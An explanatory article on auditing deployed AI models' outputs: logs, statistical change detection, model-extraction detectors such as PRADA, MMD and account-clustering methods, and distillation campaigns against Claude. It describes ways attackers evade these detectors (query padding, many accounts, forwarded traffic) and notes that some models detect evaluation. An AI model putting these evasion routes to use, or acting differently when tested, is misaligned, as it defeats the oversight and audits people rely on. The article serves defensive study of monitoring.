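# Auditing the outputs of deployed AI models to detect attacks and support compliance claims

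## What an output audit examines and how it decides that something is wrong

An output audit is a repeated, documented check of a deployed AI model's answers, and the requests behind them, against a stated baseline of normal behaviour, which the auditor measured earlier or on a trusted copy. Companies that run large language models use these audits to check whether someone is copying the model, whether an attacker planted something in its training data, and whether the deployed model is still the one they released. They also show the audit records to regulators, courts and customers as evidence that they followed a rule.

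Unlike an output audit, testing before release takes place in a controlled setting, on questions the testers chose. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such testing is not enough because real use is far more varied than any test set, a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. A filter, or guardrail, works on live traffic, but it checks one request or answer at a time and lets it through or blocks it. It can stop a request for a bomb recipe, but it cannot detect that forty accounts have together sent 100,000 unremarkable coding questions, because no single question is objectionable. An audit examines the whole collection of requests and answers, though usually too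 late to stop any one answer.

### What the logs hold

For an audit, the operator has the log of the model's inference (the running of a trained model). This inference log stores requests to the model and its answers, with metadata such as the account, time and model version. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has a convention called *Gen AI* whose field names cover much of what an auditor needs.

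| Field | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Account, payment method, network address | One customer behind many accounts |
| Time of each request | Automated traffic around the clock; the date on which behaviour changed |
| Request text and conversation identifier | Systematic coverage of a subject, repeated templates, suspicious trigger phrases |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Altered instructions, which change the answers while the model stays the same |
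| Answer text | False claims, new refusals, a change of style |
| Model requested and model that responded | Substitution or misrouting, if the label is true |
| Temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and random seed | Whether two answers are comparable at all |
| Token counts and the reason an answer ended | Unusually long outputs, answers cut short |
| Tool calls | What the model did in other systems, beyond what it wrote |

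OpenTelemetry's list has no field for the account or the means of payment, which are very important for detecting a copying campaign. The operator has to add this information from its login and billing systems, and participants in the NIST workshops complained that logs are scattered across different systems. The message text is probably the most informative field, but OpenTelemetry warns that it is likely to contain personal data, so users of the software can truncate it or filter it out under the convention. Doing so protects the operator's customers but prevents most of the content audit.

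ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, adds two records to keep with the log: a history of changes to system prompts and other configuration, and a set of cryptographic hashes of the model's components. These hashes are short fingerprints that no longer match if anyone alters a file.

### Inside and outside

Only the operator can read all this. Customers, researchers and regulators without access to the logs have to send test prompts to the model's API, the interface through which other software calls it, and compare the replies with earlier ones or with those of a trusted copy. They can't see other people's traffic, so they cannot detect copying, but they don't have to rely on the operator to tell them which model answered.

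Some APIs can return token probabilities as well as text. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a language model writes in, and before writing each one, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities on request. Their probe sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output. Sending it every hour for a year costs 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices.

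However, the provider sets the terms of outside access. A provider that recognises the test queries could keep answering them the same way while changing its responses to everything else. It can also refuse them. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, so one-token probes no longer worked on OpenRouter.

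### What each problem leaves behind

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it and using its answers. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes how an attacker usually collects thousands of question-and-answer pairs and trains a copycat model on them, at a fraction of the original cost. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It is legitimate if the other model's owner agrees; otherwise it is a form of extraction, as in the campaigns against Claude and other American models between 2024 and 2026. Signs of extraction appear in the number of requests, their coverage of a subject, and the coordination between accounts. The answers look normal because the attacker wants the model to perform at its best.

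Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves, leaves evidence in the model's answers. If the poison makes the model repeat a falsehood about a common subject, random sampling of its answers should eventually find it. A backdoor is much harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to ETSI's standard, poisoned data will probably be discovered after training, "if at all". The standard requires developers to document where they obtained public training data so that they can later check whether a reported attack affected them.

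Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named, for all requests or only for some. It changes the statistical properties of the replies, sometimes very visibly. *SLICE* (2026) describes an audit that asks a model for random output. Language models are poor random number generators, and each has its own reproducible biases. On two such prompts, the replies of the two models in the experiment barely overlapped, so a single reply was strong evidence of which model had produced it. The replies were real, but the experimenters simulated the switching between models. Tampering can also change a model's instructions without changing the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues note that users of Grok on the X platform were served a modified system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

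### From a score to an alarm

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, sets out the general form of the decision. The auditor reduces each interaction to a score Z, for instance 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered. A formula combines the scores so far into a detection statistic W, and the alarm time τ is the first moment at which W exceeds a threshold b:

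τ = min { t ≥ 1 : W(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b }

The auditor uses the baseline to choose b so that alarms are rare while the model behaves normally. The baseline has to be a distribution. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that two single answers may differ by chance alone, so comparing them doesn't show whether something is wrong.

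Chauvin and colleagues, for example, collect two equal batches of replies to "x" at different times. For each token, they average the log probability within each batch, and their statistic S is the mean absolute gap between the two sets of averages. S is almost never zero, even when the model hasn't changed, because log probabilities vary with the other requests the server is handling and with the hardware that runs the query. To learn how large S gets by chance, they pool both batches, split the pool at random into two new groups, recompute S, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. If the auditor declares a change whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, the audit will wrongly flag about 5% of harmless cases, which is its false-alarm rate.

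Power is the probability that a test flags a real problem, and it depends on the size of the problem as much as on the test. Suppose an API secretly sends 5% of its requests to a cheaper model, and each probe reveals with certainty which model replied. Ten probes will miss the substitution 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The auditor needs 59 probes for a 95% chance of catching it, and 299 if the share is 1%. If a model has a backdoor and the auditor never sends its trigger, the test raises an alarm no more often than it would on a clean model, however many probes the auditor uses.

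Choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against late or missed detections. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, tried thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations on 48 runs with an artificial drift. Stricter thresholds gave fewer false alarms but detected the drift later or missed it entirely, and none of the three detected it in every run. The study recommends no default threshold. It advises auditors to fix the acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrate the threshold on normal data from the population under audit. This seems right, if only because an auditor who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any system pass.

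### When the problem is rare

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of them abusive, and its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The detector will produce 900 true alerts and 999 false ones (0.1% of 999,000). Even with this low error rate, more than half of the flagged customers have done nothing wrong.

Catching more abusers barely reduces the share of alerts that are false. A detector that found all 1,000 would still produce 999 false alerts, so about half of its alerts would be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts beside the 900 true ones. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, in computer security generally, the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits a detector when attacks are rare.

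Detectors for AI systems can also produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that ranks a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks make up 2% of cases. When attacks make up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts are true, or roughly 250 false alerts for every true one. The share of true alerts also depends on the harmless cases. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when those cases were plainly benign and 3.9% when they were all hard to classify. So an extraction detector that works well on casual chat users may wrongly flag a paying customer who labels a million documents overnight.

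The usual remedy is a second check on the flagged accounts. If it confirms 90% of the abusive accounts and clears 99% of the innocent ones, 810 true alerts and about 10 false ones remain. This assumes that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic, because both will often flag the same innocent bulk customer.

### When the test runs every week

Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. Over a year of normal behaviour, a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of raising at least one false alarm, and the auditor should expect two or three. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) plots the same effect for repeated reliability certificates that each have a 5% chance of failing, and shows that a failure becomes practically certain over enough repetitions.

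The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm probability among the tests. For 5% over a year, each weekly test gets 5%/52, or just under 0.1%. An audit with no end date can give half of the 5% to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Both methods reduce the power to detect real shifts. For a statistic with a normal distribution, the Bonferroni correction moves the weekly threshold from 1.6 to 3.1 standard deviations above the baseline. This lowers the chance of catching a real shift of two standard deviations in a given week from 64% to 14%.

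Much of that loss comes from judging each week alone. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, a method that *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, lets small deviations add up:

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + y_i − k)

Here y_i is the latest reading, in standard deviations above the baseline, and k is half the shift that the auditor wants to catch quickly. While the system behaves normally, subtracting k keeps pulling the sum back to zero. A lasting shift makes the sum climb until it crosses a threshold h. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through fifteen readings whose mean rises after the seventh. No single reading falls outside the usual limits of three standard deviations. The cumulative sum is 0.14 after the seventh reading, rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35 and 4.98 over the next four, and passes the threshold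 of 5 on the twelfth.

With k = ½ and h = 5, and set to detect shifts in both directions, the chart gives a false alarm once every 465 readings on average and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10. A chart that tests each reading separately gives a false alarm once every 370 readings on average and takes 44 to detect the same shift, though it detects large shifts slightly faster.

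One false alarm per 465 readings is one every nine years for a weekly audit and one every 19 days for an hourly audit. Chauvin and colleagues probed 189 endpoints every hour, so at that rate they would have had about ten false alarms a day. They instead used a much stricter rule, which required the statistic to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations and also pass an absolute minimum. Over more than four months, this rule flagged 37 suspected changes.

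The textbook figures also hold only if readings are independent and the baseline is known. Xie doubts that live language models meet either condition, because users adapt to earlier answers and the retrieved documents keep changing. An operator would do better to measure the interval between false alarms on its own logs than to copy it from a table.

A long period without an alarm is weaker evidence than it looks if an adversary knows the monitor's rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves, for one monitor of this family, that the absence of an alarm only limits how many bad events could have occurred beyond the expected rate. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the deployment's length, so an attacker with four times as long can cause about twice as many extra bad events without triggering an alarm.

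### After the alarm

An alarm means that the outputs have departed from the baseline, and innocent causes are common. Drift is a change over time in the inputs or the model's behaviour that need not come from an attack. For example, students may return in September and ask different questions, or a product team may update the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds causes in the systems that run the model, including a new version of the graphics-chip software, different compiler settings, and a routing error that sends requests to a misconfigured server.

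An outsider often cannot determine why a system's outputs changed. Chauvin and colleagues' test does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, and when they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The operator can look up what its engineers changed that day, send the same prompts to a trusted copy, and split the logs by account or model version to see which ones are affected. It should also consider whether its own measurement is at fault. If a second AI model grades the answers, a rise in disagreement between that judge and human experts may come from the judge, the system being audited or a different mix of cases, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes for medicine. The same article recommends a review in proportion to the risk, and warns that switching off a suspect judge may remove a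 safeguard if the judge also blocks unsafe outputs.

The auditor needs a new baseline after a legitimate change. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* replaced a model with a smaller one in a system that was supposed to miss the correct answer at most 10% of the time. The new model missed up to 16.4% of the time with the old model's calibration, but 9.9% when calibrated on fresh data. But an auditor who resets the baseline before anyone has explained the change risks recording an attacker's work as normal behaviour.

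### What a compliance claim needs

A compliance claim is a statement that a system or its operator met a specific requirement over a specific period. For example, a company might claim that it served the advertised model to every customer in March, or that its hiring tool did not favour one group beyond a set limit. Some claims are only that checks were carried out. European law, for instance, requires some companies to keep logs and monitor their systems, and a dated file of test results, thresholds and signatures may be good evidence that they did.

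A compliance file can be complete while the system misbehaves. In ETSI's standard, operators "shall" log system and user actions but only "should" analyse the logs, so an operator could meet the binding clause with logs nobody has read. Even a test that somebody ran may have had little chance of failing. For example, an operator might promise always to serve the advertised model. Ten clean probes a month would look as good on file as 59, but neither number would prove that the operator kept the promise. The 59 would support the claim that fewer than about 5% of that month's requests went to a different model, provided that the operator chose which requests to divert at random and the probes can tell the models apart. Ten probes would miss a 5% substitution more often than not.

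An audit must also consider who made the record. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The operator supplies the model name in the log, and a hash can prove that a file is genuine but not that it produced a given answer. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators tend to assess a model once and assume that the API continues to serve it. An outside party can test that assumption by sending its own probes, but only for those requests.

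## PRADA, a statistical test for model extraction in query logs

PRADA is a statistical test for model extraction, applied to the sequence of queries one client sends to a model. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *PRADA: Protecting Against DNN Model Stealing Attacks* (DNN stands for deep neural network) and presented it at a security conference in 2019. Researchers who build extraction detectors still use it as a baseline. It was first applied to image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, so a query here is a picture.

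A slightly earlier paper, *Fraternal Twins* (2017), also uses a client's query history, in a defence for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple comparisons. The defence monitors how closely a client's queries cluster around the boundaries between classes, because an extractor has to probe those boundaries to locate them. This works when the boundaries are simple, but a deep network's boundaries are complex. PRADA needs only the queries, the predicted labels and a way to measure the distance between two queries.

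### Why an extractor's queries are oddly spaced

Juuti and colleagues considered attackers who have few real pictures, perhaps ten per class. The attacker sends these to the target model and trains a rough substitute on the answers. To learn more, the attacker makes synthetic pictures by slightly altering the ones already sent, and sends those too. In the best-known attack of this type, the attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, so all the synthetic pictures lie at almost exactly the same distance from their originals.

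An ordinary client's pictures should have no such regularity. The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's queries to do the same. The mathematical result doesn't quite prove this, because it concerns two random points, while PRADA measures the distance from each query to the nearest earlier one. But in their experiments, the honest clients' distances did form rough bell curves, while the attackers' distances clustered around a few values.

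### The algorithm

For each client, the system keeps a list D of distances. For each class c, it also keeps a "growing set" G_c of that client's earlier queries and a threshold T_c. Each new query x goes through four steps:

1. The model predicts a class c for x.
2. The system measures the distance from x to every query in G_c and adds the smallest, d_min, to D. For pictures this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their pixel values.
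3. If d_min is greater than T_c, x joins G_c. The system then recalculates T_c as the mean minus one standard deviation of the minimum distances recorded for the set, but never lowers it.
4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, the system leaves out any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes a statistic W on the rest. If W is below a threshold δ, it raises an alarm.

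PRADA saves memory and computing time by leaving near-copies of earlier pictures out of the growing set. Juuti and colleagues estimated that the set would take 1 to 30 megabytes per client.

W comes from the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check of whether a set of numbers could have come from a normal distribution:

W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

Here x_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the a_i are fixed constants derived from the expected values of a sorted normal sample. The denominator measures the spread of the distances, and the numerator measures how much of that spread a normal distribution would account for. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances fit a normal distribution poorly.

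Two invented lists of ten distances show how the test statistic behaves. For ten values, the sum in the numerator is 0.5739 times the gap between the largest and smallest, plus 0.3291 times the gap between the second largest and second smallest, plus the next three gaps inwards multiplied by 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399 respectively.

| | Ordinary client | Extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, in order | 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 9, 10, 12 |
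| Weighted sum of the gaps | 10.62 | 8.75 |
| Sum of squared deviations | 114.0 | 117.6 |
| W | 0.99 | 0.65 |

W separates the two lists because seven of the extractor's ten distances are identical. A test of spread alone would not separate them, since they are about equally spread out. With δ at 0.95, only the second list would raise an alarm. In practice, ten distances are too few because W varies a lot by chance in small samples, so the test starts only after 100.

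Juuti and colleagues also tried two other tests of normality and chose this one because W differed most between honest and attacking clients. They recommend a training period with only honest traffic, after which the operator sets the threshold δ, which is not a p-value, as high as it can go without causing a false alarm. The baseline is therefore the normal spacing of queries for one service, and the threshold may be useless for another.

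### Experiments on digits and road signs

The experiments used two target models. One recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images, and the other recognised German road signs in 43 classes from a collection called GTSRB. Four attacks ran against them:

- Tramèr, published in 2016, sends random pixels and then searches along lines between them for class boundaries.
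- Papernot, from 2017, alters real pictures in small fixed steps.
- T-RND, which Juuti and colleagues devised, takes larger steps towards randomly chosen classes.
- COLOR, also theirs, shifts the colours of a picture at random, and they tried it only on road signs.

The test for false alarms used 30 simulated honest clients, who each sent 6,000 pictures. Some clients drew on the same collection as the target model, some on a similar one (US postal digits or Belgian road signs), and some sent random pixels. A further test imitated a car approaching a sign, with 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each taken closer than the last. One or more alarms within a block of 50 honest queries counted as one false alarm.

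The table gives the number of queries each attacker had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

| Model and threshold δ | False alarms | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not tried |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tried |
| Road signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Road signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
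| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out the car sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched to synthetic pictures, which happened at query 100 for the digit model. The Tramèr attack went undetected much longer because it started with thousands of random pictures, but it hardly works on deep networks. After 102,400 queries, its substitute agreed with the digit model only 6.3% of the time.

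On an easy task, an attacker may copy most of a model's ability before PRADA has enough distances to test, so even an early alarm may not prevent much. With T-RND, the substitute for the digit model already had an agreement score of 82.9% after the 100 real pictures, before the attacker had sent anything that PRADA could detect. Another 102,300 queries would have raised it to 97.9%. Road signs were harder to learn, and the score at the same stage was 32.0%.

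The road-sign results also show how sensitive the test is to δ. With δ at 0.87, the test missed T-RND, whose large steps happened to produce distances much like those between real road-sign photographs. Raising δ to 0.94 caught it but also produced many false alarms on the car sequences. Photographs of the same sign are close together and photographs of different signs are far apart, so the distances between a legitimate car's queries don't form a bell curve either. This is quite a serious limitation, since cars are the most obvious users of a road-sign model. Juuti and colleagues conceded that PRADA perhaps "cannot be reliably deployed in all scenarios".

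### Padding and multiple accounts

An attacker who knows the rule can add dummy queries that make the distances look normal again. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take 300% to 1,000% more queries, depending on the attack and the model. The true number may be higher, because they calculated the distances the attacker would need but did not make images that produce them, and several simple ways of making such images failed. If the estimate is right, an attacker who pays per query could evade the test by paying four to eleven times the original bill.

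Spreading the queries over many accounts is a bigger problem for PRADA, which examines one client at a time. Juuti and colleagues accepted that an attacker with enough clients could circumvent it. In the slides for their 2019 talk, they described robust detection as "still an open problem".

### Extraction with natural images

Much of the same group soon showed that an attacker may not need synthetic queries. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) studied Knockoff nets, an attack that sends the target model ordinary photographs from the internet, whatever they show, and trains a substitute on the probabilities it returns. With 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, their substitutes reached between 75% and 97% of the accuracy of five target models. One target graded eye disease from retinal scans and shared no labels with ImageNet.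 Real photographs have no fixed step size, so they lack the regularity that PRADA tests for.

Atli and colleagues proposed a different check, which uses a second classifier to separate pictures resembling the target's training data from all others. It detected up to 99% of the attacker's queries. Its accuracy depends on how much the two groups of pictures overlap. An early version of the work, the poster *Stealing Complex DNN Models*, reports accuracies of 93% or more on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, Caltech256, the classifier recognised only 63% of benign queries and 56% of anomalous ones. ImageNet contains 42% of Caltech's labels, which probably explains the lower accuracy.

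The check also assumes that honest customers send only pictures like the training data and that attackers can't get such pictures. If an attacker has pictures from the same distribution, extraction works better, and Atli and colleagues acknowledge that no detection method of the time, including their own, applied.

### Comparing an account with the training data

Single pictures are a poor basis for judgement, since honest users send odd ones and attackers send some that look normal. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, therefore score an account's most recent queries together. Their detector, ADD, keeps a sliding window of the last N queries from each account, stored as the numerical features that the target model computes from a picture. It sorts them by predicted class and compares the mean μ and covariance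 matrix Σ of each group with those of the training pictures in that class. The gap between the two is the squared Fréchet distance:

d_c = ‖μ_train − μ_account‖² + tr[Σ_train + Σ_account − 2(Σ_train Σ_account)^½]

The first term grows when the account's pictures are centred somewhere else, and the second grows when they vary differently. The account's score is the average of d_c over the classes, weighted by how many of the account's queries fall in each class.

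Mei and colleagues ran PRADA on the same tests. In one, the target model was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the attacker sent pictures from the related CIFAR-100. With its threshold set to let through 95% of legitimate queries, PRADA also let through 95.5% of the attacker's, no better than chance. ADD let through none, with a window of only eight queries. When the target was instead trained on CIFAR-100 and the attacker sent CIFAR-10 pictures, those pictures looked more like the training data. ADD then let through 11% even with a window of 256, while PRADA let through 70%. The comparison is a little unfair because PRADA was not designed to detect attacks that use natural pictures, but these had become the more effective attacks.

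Once ADD flags an account, the system answers its queries with random labels. This reduced the accuracy of a stolen CIFAR-10 model from 87% to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A false alarm would therefore seriously harm an honest customer, who would receive random labels with no sign that anything was wrong.

The whole method depends on what Mei and colleagues call their fundamental assumption, that honest queries resemble the training data more than malicious ones do. This is reasonable for a classifier with a narrow purpose, but much less reasonable for a large language model, because its training data includes so much text that almost any question resembles some of it. Mei and colleagues also left attacks from many accounts to future work.

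### What observation alone can't detect

Each of these detectors failed against attackers whose queries looked more like honest ones, and theorists have asked whether any detector could avoid this. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats the extractor as a learner who chooses which examples to have labelled. One defence it examines fails against passive learning, in which the learner doesn't choose examples strategically. It concludes that there may be "no free lunch", and that a provider might have to give less accurate answers to prevent extraction.

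Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, covers any defence that judges clients by the distribution of their queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops adversarial clients from reverse engineering it. Karchmer proves that no efficient defence of this type can be both, even for models as simple as small decision trees. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe. Under that assumption, an attacker can choose queries that no efficient test can distinguish from honest ones and still learn the model from the answers. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't provide a practical attack on a language model.

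In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. prove upper limits on the detection rate of detectors that compare each query with earlier ones, and relate these limits to false alarms. They study attackers who use repeated queries to find an input that the model misclassifies, a problem related to model extraction.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives the most concrete limits for language models. Suppose that in any given week, with probability π, a group of honest users asks exactly what a group of extractors would ask. A test must then flag those users as often as it flags the extractors. If its overall false-alarm rate may not exceed α, its power can't exceed α/π. If α is 1% and such a group appears one week in four, no test can catch the extractors more than 4% of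 the time.

A monitor that runs for long enough will eventually detect extractors who differ even slightly from honest users. Khilar shows that the best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where D measures how much a campaign changes the weekly scores. For α = 1% and D = 0.1, the test takes about 46 weeks, and halving D doubles that time.

Staying hidden also limits what the attacker can collect. In Khilar's data, about 1.5% of ordinary queries were about the subject the attacker wanted. Over twelve weeks and 19,680 queries, ordinary traffic would include about 290 such queries. The attacker could add only about 51 more before a monitor that knew which accounts to watch could detect the excess. This allowance grows only with the square root of the number of queries. A real monitor doesn't know which accounts to watch, so it would need a larger excess to detect the attack.

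### Detectors for language models

PRADA does not transfer from images to text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied its original procedure to written queries and found that it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is about as informative as chance. The distances between sentences don't have the regularities that PRADA relies on in images.

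Their own detector ignores spacing and asks whether a whole window of traffic covers the same ground as usual. A small model first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the window X with past honest traffic Y by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

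The function k is high for two similar queries and near zero for two unrelated ones. If X and Y come from the same distribution, queries are on average as similar across the two sets as within them, so the result is close to zero. The operator sets the threshold by comparing batches of honest traffic with each other, which requires no examples of attacks.

With windows of 1,500 queries, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest windows and caught every window that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries were the attacker's, and 59.0% when the share was 5%. Detection depends heavily on window size. In a sensitivity test with a 5% attacker share, the detector caught only 1.2% of 100-query windows.

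The reference traffic has to be free of attack queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong replaced 10% of it with attack queries, the detector treated that mixture as normal. It flagged 93.9% of the windows of purely honest traffic and none of the windows in which 10% of the queries came from the attacker.

These results may overstate the method's performance in practice, since the honest and hostile queries usually came from different datasets and a detector can succeed by telling the datasets apart. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, supports this suspicion. It tested PRADA, MMD and an older detector, SEAT, which looks for pairs of similar queries. MMD and SEAT recognised an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but neither could reliably distinguish ordinary traffic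 from an attack that drew its questions from a fixed pool, 80% of which were prompts written by real chat users. The test used batches of 50 queries and only four held-out batches of honest traffic, which is too little data to estimate error rates precisely.

### Searching for accounts that move together

MMD can pool the traffic of many accounts, but it doesn't identify which ones are extracting the model. Khilar studied this harder problem for a provider that sees every query but has no payment or network data to link the accounts. In experiments on WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations, he split each extraction campaign among 50 inserted accounts, none of which sent more queries than a typical user. The per-account tests caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

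Khilar's most robust method represents the difference between each account's topics and the previous month's traffic as an arrow in a space of topics. It scales all the arrows to the same length and looks for a group that point the same way. Padding an account with ordinary questions shortens its arrow but barely changes its direction, so the scaling removes much of the benefit of padding. Khilar fixed the method in advance and ran it once on 17 later weeks of data. In the main setting, it caught unpadded campaigns every week and campaigns with half their queries padded in 57% of weeks. It raised false alarms in 1.9% of weeks, against a target of 1%. It caught a campaign designed to be as hard to detect as possible in only 4% of weeks.

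Campaigns that evaded detection collected less useful training data. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected and tested it on school mathematics. The campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. That figure comes from one small model and one benchmark, and it doesn't cover an attacker who forwards real customers' requests. Such an attacker has an unlimited supply of natural questions, and if the forwarded traffic matches that of ordinary users, the α/π limit applies and no test of the queries alone can detect it.

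The method's false alarms are predictable. Ten honest accounts triggered it every week when they worked through a standard mathematics test, as a company might do before choosing a model. Khilar attributes this to the monitor detecting any coordinated shift of topic, whatever the reason. The detection rate also fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew slowly while the monitor was still learning what was normal.

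The experiments made detection easier by having the attacker's accounts make up between 14% and 50% of those under observation. In a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attacker accounts would be only 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms low. A large provider therefore can't expect to find a campaign by running this test on all its customers.

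Khilar suggests that a provider could also slow a suspicious group of accounts at random times and check whether other accounts take over the work. This test flagged every simulated campaign that reassigned its work in this way, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams with a backup account.

Query analysis looks more useful when the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts. Given 30% of them, which a provider might have linked through payments or network addresses, Khilar's method recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. The thresholds were tuned on the test data and the size of the campaign was known in advance, so a provider would probably recover somewhat less.

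## Distillation campaigns against Claude and other US models, 2024 to 2026

Khilar's monitor had only the text of the queries. A company that sells access to a model also knows who paid for each account and where its requests came from. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described what it had found in such records in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers).

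| Laboratory | Exchanges | What its requests concentrated on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of software tools |

MiniMax sent about four-fifths of the requests and DeepSeek less than 1%. Each account sent about 690 requests on average, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could easily exceed.

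Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the laboratories reached Claude through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

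### Signals in the traffic

Anthropic's example prompt, which approximates those it saw, instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst, deliver insights "grounded in real data" and show complete reasoning. Any company building a reporting tool might write the same prompt and send it with every request.

Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. If 300 accounts send 30,000 such prompts between them, each averages only 100, so no single account stands out. But 300 unrelated customers are very unlikely to paraphrase the same instructions by chance. The varied wording also suggests that someone is collecting training examples. A commercial application usually repeats one fixed instruction and changes only the customer's data, whereas someone training a model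 wants many wordings and tasks so that it learns more than one form of question.

The subject of the requests is another signal, because honest customers collectively ask about almost everything, while the campaigns concentrated on abilities valuable for training. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an existing answer and write it out step by step. Thousands of these reconstructed explanations are good material for teaching a model to reason, but few ordinary users need them. The accounts also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever the grader scores highly, so Claude was in effect training DeepSeek's model.

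DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which means dividing work among many accounts or servers so that none reaches its limit. Accounts controlled by one scheduling program start, pause and speed up together, unlike those of independent customers, who have different busy hours.

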